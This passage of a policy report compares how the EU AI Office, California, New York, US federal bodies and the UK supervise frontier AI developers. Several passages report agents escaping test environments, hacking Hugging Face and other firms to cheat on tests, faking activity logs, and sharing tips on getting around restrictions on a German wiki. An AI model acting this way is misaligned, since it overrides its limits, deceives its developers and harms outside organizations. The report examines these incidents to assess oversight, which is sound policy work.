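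The exception for financial institutions concerns where AI supervision meets bank supervision. The ECB gave an opinion on this in March 2026, before the law passed. Under the AI Act, the national authority that supervises a bank also checks the high-risk AI the bank uses to provide financial services. The ECB can therefore supervise a large bank's capital while a national authority supervises its credit-scoring software. The national authority must tell the ECB about anything it finds that could matter for the bank's soundness.

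| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the model's developer or a company in the same group | AI Office |
| An AI feature inside a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A chatbot that an unrelated company builds on the model | National authority |
| An employer's use of the developer's chatbot to screen applicants | National authority |
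| A medical device with the developer's AI inside | National authority |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The legislators said they made the changes for coherence, clarity and effectiveness, and because of these products' wide reach. A developer no longer faces 27 possible interpretations of the rules for its own chatbot. But a single failure can still involve both EU and national supervisors. If a chatbot discriminates against job applicants, the AI Office would examine the developer and a national authority would examine the employer.

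Centralization has also left a barrier to sharing information within the Commission. Officials may use information collected under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. If the Commission learned something about ChatGPT while supervising it as a search engine, for example, the AI Office could not use that information against OpenAI without the company's consent.

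### The powers in force since August

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- It can demand documents and other information. Stan reports that a company can be fined simply for refusing.
- It can evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how a company must give technical access and how the Commission appoints independent experts.
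- It can require corrective measures, from better safeguards to withdrawing the model from the EU market.
- It can impose fines, after the company has had a chance to see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

The duties took effect in August 2025 for new models, but developers of models already on the market then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

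The Omnibus gives the AI Office wider powers over AI systems. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can ask a national authority to inspect on their behalf. If a company obstructs the officials, a national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

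Under these inspection powers, officials may enter only premises in the EU. They could visit a developer's European office but not the Californian one where its engineers train and test the models. The AI Office has to examine the models through the documents and technical access the Act provides for, and has no equivalent of the bank examiner who can visit a bank's headquarters.

### How others can prompt the AI Office to act

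A national authority that suspects a developer's chatbot of breaking the rules can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The request must name the company, describe the facts and explain the suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why not. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over models when their own work requires it.

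National authorities have less influence here than under the GDPR. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of a request but can turn it down. This should prevent the long disputes that slowed the Meta case, but it means nobody at national level can correct the AI Office as the joint board corrected Ireland. Four months is also a long wait for a first answer about a product that its developer may replace in the meantime.

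A panel of 60 independent scientists can also prompt the AI Office to act. The panel can request information and formally alert the office to a possible systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This "qualified alert" allows the office to use its powers but does not require it to.

National authorities can also ask the panel for help. Under its rules, published on EUR-Lex, they send requests through the AI Office, which must handle them promptly. A small country could therefore use expertise it could not hire itself, without the EU having to take over the case.

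Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool for members of the public, a whistleblower tool for employees of AI companies and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The whistleblower tool may matter most, because employees can tell the Office things its officials would not know to ask about.

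### A year of duties without powers

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had duties that the AI Office could not enforce. It spent the year receiving information and holding technical talks with companies. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission's interim plan was to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months.

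Access to models depended on the developers' goodwill. In May 2026 the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with dangerous cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI had just volunteered access to its own latest model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Anthropic had not agreed after four or five meetings. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Later that month Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to learn more, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

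The Commission was not fully prepared for access either. When OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5, a spokesperson could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or the wider Commission department responsible for technology would receive it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA.

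Because the AI Office had no powers, it learned most from the company that wanted to cooperate. A national authority would have had the same problem, and developers would probably have given it less attention, since it could offer them only one country's goodwill.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect. It sent providers a document called "Simple request for information". Mätzler says the questions covered the general duties of all providers, such as documentation, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk.

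Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These are sensible questions for a supervisor that wants to understand a company's safety work as a whole, and a fixed checklist might have missed some of them.

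Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some providers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This is a normal use of a supervisor's discretion, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the AI Office treats developers consistently, since they cannot compare what it learned informally from one developer with what it formally demanded from another.

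The AI Office sent a separate set of requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published little or nothing. A company that ignores a request receives a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By then the AI Office also had serious incidents to deal with. In July, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software. According to Stan, they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both developers told EU officials about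 their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), and the Commission was in talks with them before its powers began.

Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the two companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents inadequate and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting the same day on models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

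*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, it had opened no formal proceedings against either company.

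| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models hacked other organizations |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | First formal requests to providers |
| 7 September | Commission confirms a report from OpenAI about a German website |
| 9 October | News of formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation |

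A little over four months is too short to judge the AI Office by its results. It sent its first requests quickly and did not accept the documents the companies chose to provide. But Ireland's Facebook inquiry showed that an early start does not mean a case will end soon. If the Commission opens proceedings in December, it will do so about five months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

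### Whether the Act covers escapes during testing

The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told Euronews in October that this could put them outside the AI Office's authority. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could instead treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

Both sides can find support in the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stan also describes the Commission as having the power to evaluate models before release, which would be hard to use under the lawyers' reading.

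The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions either. A developer could argue that it intended the test to stay in a closed environment, and that an escape doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. That argument seems weaker once an agent has broken into another company's systems, but a court might still accept it, because the Act's rules on real-world testing mainly concern planned product trials.

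The exclusion for work before release may also be a weaker defence if the developer was already selling the escaped model in the EU when it ran the test. An unreleased model is the harder case, and it matters more for safety because of the risks of internal use.

A narrow reading of the Act would limit central and national supervision in Europe equally, since a German or Irish authority would face the same exemption. Californian and US federal authorities would then have the clearest claim over a Californian developer's internal research. The EU could amend the Act, but until it did, its powers over frontier models would mostly begin when the models went on sale.

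### Staff and expertise

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its powers began, according to Stan. Some months earlier, the Commission had told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The two counts may cover different staff, or some people may have left.

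If all 36 people only examined the three to ten frontier developers, each developer would have about four to 12 examiners, fewer than the Federal Reserve had for each of the largest American banks in 2014. The AI Office's real number per developer is probably lower, because its evaluators also have to develop test methods and advise on policy.

The Omnibus has given the AI Office more work by adding systems such as ChatGPT to those it supervises. Under its recitals, the Commission should provide enough money, equipment and permanent staff with deep technical knowledge. But this is subject to the normal EU budget, so the law doesn't guarantee any particular number of posts. The AI Office can charge a company for the cost of supervising its AI systems, but only if the company has broken the rules. The Office therefore can't count on these charges to fund hiring, whereas the ECB collects fees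 every year.

The AI Office can also bring in outside experts and auditors, and staff from national authorities if those authorities agree. It could therefore form joint teams of EU and national officials, like those that supervise large banks, without another change in the law. These teams would help less than they did in banking because so few national officials have examined a frontier model.

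The scientific panel partly makes up for the shortage. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and specialists in testing models, cyberattacks and measuring computing power. They serve two-year terms and publish declarations of interests. Most are academics with other jobs, so the panel is better suited to advising on how to test a model than to spending weeks testing it. At most three members may come from any one country, and at least 80% must be from the EU and its closest partners in Europe. These limits help the panel's legitimacy with member states but exclude some specialists in Britain and the United States.

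The AI Office has more relevant expertise than most national authorities could gather, but it would have trouble examining several models at once, particularly if two or three developers released new ones in the same month.

### National authorities that were not ready

The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it. Many were named late, and in July 2026 EU legislators gave this delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or border checks. The rules for such uses will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Late technical standards also contributed to the postponement.

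The EU postponed much of what national authorities were supposed to enforce, but the AI Office's powers over models began on time, and it started work with a small team. If the EU had made national authorities responsible for supervising models as well, developers might have faced active supervision in a few countries and none in others.

Once a country has named an authority, that authority also needs legal powers under national law, a budget and staff who can read a technical file. Some national regulators have good engineers, as Italy's data protection authority showed in its case against Meta. But a country's strongest technical team may work for a different regulator from the one that enforces the AI Act.

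At a November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, which brings member states together, national authorities discussed their experience with market surveillance and with the practices that the Act bans, according to Uuk. The 16-month delay to the high-risk rules gives them time to hire. The delay matters little to companies that build frontier models, because the AI Office would supervise their models in any case.

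### What Brussels can learn from a distance

A host supervisor can read a developer's documents and test its model from almost anywhere. Much of its other information comes from the developer, which decides what to report and when. One of the 2026 incidents took place on a German website, so that incident is a useful test of whether being close to the harm helps.

In the spring, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages there, sharing answers to test questions and tips on getting around their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). This went on for two months. Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed them the next day. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks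 (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

On 7 September the Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. Companies must report serious incidents within a time limit, which Fortune (2026) puts at 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. If OpenAI reported in the summer, the system worked without the public knowing, but if it reported only after the researchers had published, the AI Office learned about an incident in Germany no earlier than the public did. Without the date, outsiders also cannot judge the Commission's own response.

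The messages were in German on a public website, so a local authority could have found them as easily as the researchers did. But being local was of little use unless someone was responsible for looking. A national cybersecurity agency might have that responsibility, but it would also need to know that thousands of anonymous posts came from one developer's agents, and OpenAI was best placed to confirm this.

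In the autumn, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic which parts of the EU their incidents had affected, so it was relying on American companies for facts about harm within the EU. National authorities could help, because an organization that suffers a break-in may already have reported it to a national cybersecurity agency or data protection authority. The AI Office could compare those reports with the developers' accounts and use any mismatch to decide what to investigate next.

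Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to get access to models and evaluate them itself instead of relying on what companies report (Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026)). In an open letter, several civil society groups similarly argue that the strictest duties in the Act depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

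Access to the model would solve only part of the problem. If a developer says its model can't help with a cyberattack, evaluators in Brussels can repeat the test. They can't easily find out from the model whether the company ran other tests with worse results, whether staff raised objections, or how securely the company keeps the model on its own servers, so they need internal records or people willing to talk. An authority in California with inspection powers could look for both, while the AI Office has to know enough to ask for the right document.

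Even evaluators with full access may learn less in future. They often rely on a model's written reasoning to see why it acted as it did, so the Commission is worried about reports that new models are harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a supervisor at the developer's headquarters would have much the same difficulty as one in Brussels.

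## What US states and national bodies have done

Neither the AI Office nor California's officials can inspect the Californian offices where most frontier models are built. California's law, SB 53, relies mainly on what developers write about themselves. Other authorities each have part of what a supervisor needs. The British government has people who can test a model, and the US Federal Trade Commission can force a company to hand over documents.

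### What California's law requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first US law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses the contents but must follow them, and if it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. For models it uses internally, it sends the state a confidential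 summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach as "trust but verify". Developers have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. But the law gives officials few ways to check, and no power to enter a developer's offices, demand the test logs behind a summary or run a model. In Wills's terms, California receives some non-public information but has little discretion to follow it up.

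Employees are the state's best independent source of information about developers. The law protects those who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response.

Under the law, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the incident reports, can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Within California, the law centralizes regulation by overriding any rules that cities and counties have adopted since January 2025 on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

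### An attack that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was the law's first serious test. KQED called it one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own. The models took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for a hearing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

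At the hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of Cal OES said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and this leads to death or injury.
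- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to produce it doesn't count.

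Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the last category could have applied. There is a reasonable argument that it did, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test meant to measure hacking, not to make them deceive OpenAI. The state would still have had to show that the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Assembly's paper doesn't mention this category when it summarizes what developers must report.

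The AI Act's exemption for research and testing creates a similar problem in the EU, so moving supervision from one level to the other would not have closed the gap.

Private researchers learned more about OpenAI's agents than California did. OpenAI gave two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access to its records. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period from 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. It also got them to agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A supervisor with the right to demand documents would not have had to accept those limits.

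California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. Even if the attack wasn't reportable under SB 53, the law could still apply, because it also prohibits large developers from ignoring their own safety frameworks or misleading the public about following them. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, whereas the AI Office can fine a company up to 3%.

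Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he isn't a neutral judge of his own bill. Still, it would have required yearly audits by outside auditors, who might have asked about OpenAI's test environment before anything escaped from it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

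### Ten posts in California

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 for Cal OES to run the reporting system, and eight positions and $2.2 million for the state Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads. The figures come from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), which in March recommended leaving both requests open.

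When legislators passed SB 53, they had no estimate of what it would cost Cal OES, because late amendments gave the agency its role after the cost analysis was done. Cal OES had 1,914 posts in the proposed budget, but its main work is responding to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. It also has a cybersecurity centre, whose website links to the portal where Cal OES accepts reports from developers and the public.

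Outsiders can't tell how many reports have arrived, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests and Cal OES's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The summary may not settle this, since a low count could mean either that developers had few incidents or that they decided, as with the Hugging Face attack, that what happened didn't count as one.

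California also has to compete with developers for specialists. Since contributing to the study by Ziosi and colleagues, Michael Chen has moved from Oxford to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who wrote about entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, has joined OpenAI. Three career moves are limited evidence, but one good hire makes a real difference in an office with two posts for this work.

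### Stronger powers on paper

On 18 September, after the summer's incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

The agencies' recommendations came out two months later. Under them, the state would set minimum standards itself, and developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In an emergency, the state could order a developer to shut a model down. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

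California relied on outside experts for this work, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, who had been a senior adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute. A state can evidently get policy advice from people with federal experience, but examining developers year-round would take permanent staff.

Most of the proposals are still recommendations. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January, and that faster changes generally need a two-thirds vote or another special procedure. Two recent laws create parts of an auditing system. SB 813 sets up state-approved organizations that can assess models, and the criteria for approving these organizations are due in May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to have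 an audit.

If California adopted all the recommendations, it would have clearer authority over work inside the laboratories than the AI Office has. Independent testers would do most of the examining, so the state would need fewer examiners, but it would still need people who could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

### New York's office in a financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same approach as California's SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the act aligns directly with California's law instead of adding to a patchwork of state rules.

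New York instead put its oversight office, known as DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Officials there are used to receiving confidential filings and questioning companies about them, which is closer to supervising a developer than disaster management is. But financial examiners don't know how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

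In September 2026, New York announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, its new AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, the new deputy director, is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. His experience is useful for setting up registration and reporting, but the office will also need engineers to check what developers tell it.

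New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register with DIGIT, so the state has had nothing to enforce yet. The state attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also protect New Yorkers from other AI harms to their safety and privacy, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026). It may therefore spend much of its time on matters other than frontier models.

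The two states' rules differ in some details. New York requires developers to report a critical incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A developer could meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so this difference is more a nuisance than a conflict. A larger problem would arise if the two offices interpreted similar definitions differently, and nobody can know whether they will until both have handled the same incident.

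States have adopted similar laws without a central authority requiring it. Illinois has enacted one too, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A White House official nevertheless told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. The frontier laws are weak evidence for that complaint because they are so similar, though it may or may not hold for other state AI laws.

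States could also share what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. A small state could then learn about an incident without running its own reporting system. But sharing reports doesn't provide the staff to check them, and it increases the risk of leaks.

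### Federal testers and federal investigators

The main federal body for testing models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced in August 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary. CAISI can tell a developer about faults it finds, but it can't order the developer to fix them or delay the release.

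Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, more than three times what California later proposed for SB 53. That is still very little for a national body that may have to test every major developer's models. CAISI can evaluate a model more freely when the developer has published its weights. In 2025 it evaluated several publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published criticisms of their security.

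The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and has preferred voluntary cooperation with developers to binding rules. A presidential order that December called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Voluntary cooperation can work well while companies want the government's help, for instance in finding security flaws, but it works less well after an accident, when a company has reasons to limit what officials see.

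The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use subpoenas to legally compel companies to provide evidence. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

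Those are stronger ways of getting information than California has under SB 53. By contrast, members of Congress had asked OpenAI for important records about the Hugging Face attack, with little success by September, according to Mission Local. But the FTC is using a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety, which is a different question from whether the company's next model is safe.

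Federal capacity is therefore split between CAISI, which can test models but can't compel anyone, and the FTC, which can compel companies but isn't set up to test frontier models. An agency that could both test models and compel companies would look much more like a bank supervisor.

### When the government is also a customer

A central government may want to use the models it oversees, and its interests as a buyer can conflict with its duties as a supervisor. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

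In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

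The dispute was about buying software, not supervising its developer, and a military customer may have good reasons to refuse a supplier's conditions. But developers will notice what happened, and one that sells to federal agencies might hesitate to challenge a federal supervisor for fear of losing contracts. Officials might also be reluctant to restrict a model that the military relies on. The supervisor would need firm independence from the departments that buy AI.

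California can't fully supervise developers' work for the federal government, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activities. As a developer does more work for federal agencies, more of its work may fall outside the state's supervision.

### Britain's access and Australia's surprise

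The UK's AI Security Institute has achieved a lot with almost no legal power. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. No law requires developers to let the institute test their models or to act on its findings.

Even so, the British institute has had better access than some authorities with more formal power. The California Assembly's paper cites the institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, dated 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced its plan to give selected organizations early access to the model. A month later, the European Commission, which also relied on developers' goodwill at the time, still had no access to Mythos. The institute had spent more than two years building a team whose test results were useful to developers.

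Developers can withdraw that access, and the institute cannot order them to act on a worrying result. It has the expertise of a good supervisor but not the authority, and this lack of authority matters most when a developer disagrees with its findings.

A country that has neither a close relationship with a developer nor prompt reports from it can be slow to learn of a breach even in its own government's systems, as Australia was. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

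California's law would not have helped much. The breach probably fell below the law's thresholds. Even when Cal OES receives a report, SB 53 expressly allows it to share the report with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. This is an example of the spillover problem, since California's legislators wrote the reporting rules for California and the United States, and some of the harm happened elsewhere.

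### Where the expertise is

The table compares the main bodies by staffing, access and powers. The Californian figures are proposals from early 2026, and the others come from different dates, so they show rough scale rather than an exact ranking.

| Body | Staff or money | What it can see | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 posts, $618,000 | Incident reports and risk summaries | Reviews reports, but can't inspect or fine |
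| California attorney general | 8 posts, $2.2 million | Whistleblowers' reports and evidence from investigations | Can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| DIGIT, New York | First full-time employee in September 2026 | Incident reports and quarterly risk assessments, from 2027 | Registers developers; law carries civil penalties |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Models, by voluntary agreement | Can't order changes or block a release |
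| FTC | Existing investigators | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Can act against unfair or deceptive practices |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Models, by voluntary agreement | Almost none |
| EU AI Office | 36 people in its evaluation unit | Documents and models, by legal right | Can fine developers and restrict models |

Technical expertise doesn't correspond to the level of government. The UK institute and CAISI are both national bodies, but the institute has a large technical staff while CAISI has modest funding. The EU's AI Office is more central than either, yet its evaluation unit is much smaller than the UK institute. Expertise doesn't correspond to legal power either, since the UK institute has almost no legal power.

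Being near the developers has helped less than one might expect. California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, but its officials had no special knowledge of the Hugging Face attack because they had no legal reason to be inside either company. The British institute, based in London, announced in 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco to be closer to the developers. The move fits the American bank studies, in which federal examiners did better when they worked close to the banks.

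Pay probably matters, though it can't be the whole explanation. The British institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 in 2025, far above normal civil service salaries. But California proposed to spend about $309,000 for each of its two posts at Cal OES, even if part of that was for the reporting system and other costs. The state's main problem was the small number of posts rather than the funding for each.

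The bodies differ most clearly in what they were created to do. Britain asked its institute to test models, so the institute hired people who could test them, and developers had a reason to give them access. California asked Cal OES to collect reports, which two people can do. New York started with a compliance lawyer because its first task is to register companies and receive their filings. A state with a mandate to examine models could presumably hire examiners too, but it would compete for them with CAISI, the AI Office and the developers.

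Britain's lead may also come partly from timing, since its institute began hiring in 2023, before most governments were looking for the same people. An authority that starts now, at any level, will find fewer specialists available and will have to pay them more.

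## The US dispute over federal preemption of state AI law

In the United States, several authorities each supervise part of frontier AI development. Congress could replace them with a single supervisor, or it could cancel the state rules without replacing them. Americans call both options preemption, although they would have nearly opposite effects on how closely developers are supervised.

### Three kinds of preemption

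The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces, and courts interpret the wording. In field preemption, courts conclude that Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left the states no room. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. The Court still let California halt new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state's reasons were economic.

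Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both federal and state law, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals. Obeying both is rarely impossible. In 1963 the Supreme Court let California turn away avocados with less than 8% oil, even if they met federal standards for ripeness, because growers could satisfy both rules by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

An express preemption clause can set a floor, which would let a state demand faster incident reports than federal law does, or a ceiling, which would prevent that. Congress can set either, and so can an agency using powers that Congress gave it, but a president cannot do so alone.

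### How bank law separates rules from supervision

National banks have had a federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), since the 1860s. The National Bank Act restricts visitorial powers, meaning a government's right to inspect a company's books and oversee its conduct. Michigan wanted to register and inspect a mortgage company owned by Wachovia, a national bank. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that only the OCC could supervise the mortgage business, even though the company had a state charter.

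New York's attorney general had meanwhile asked several national banks for lending data to see whether they charged minority borrowers more. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop the inquiry. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Court held 5–4 that a state may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law, because suing a company is different from inspecting it. But the Court barred the attorney general from using the office's own subpoenas to demand the banks' records.

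States can therefore write rules for national banks and enforce them in court, while federal officials examine the banks. One weakness is that state prosecutors, who can't examine the banks themselves, may never learn of a violation.

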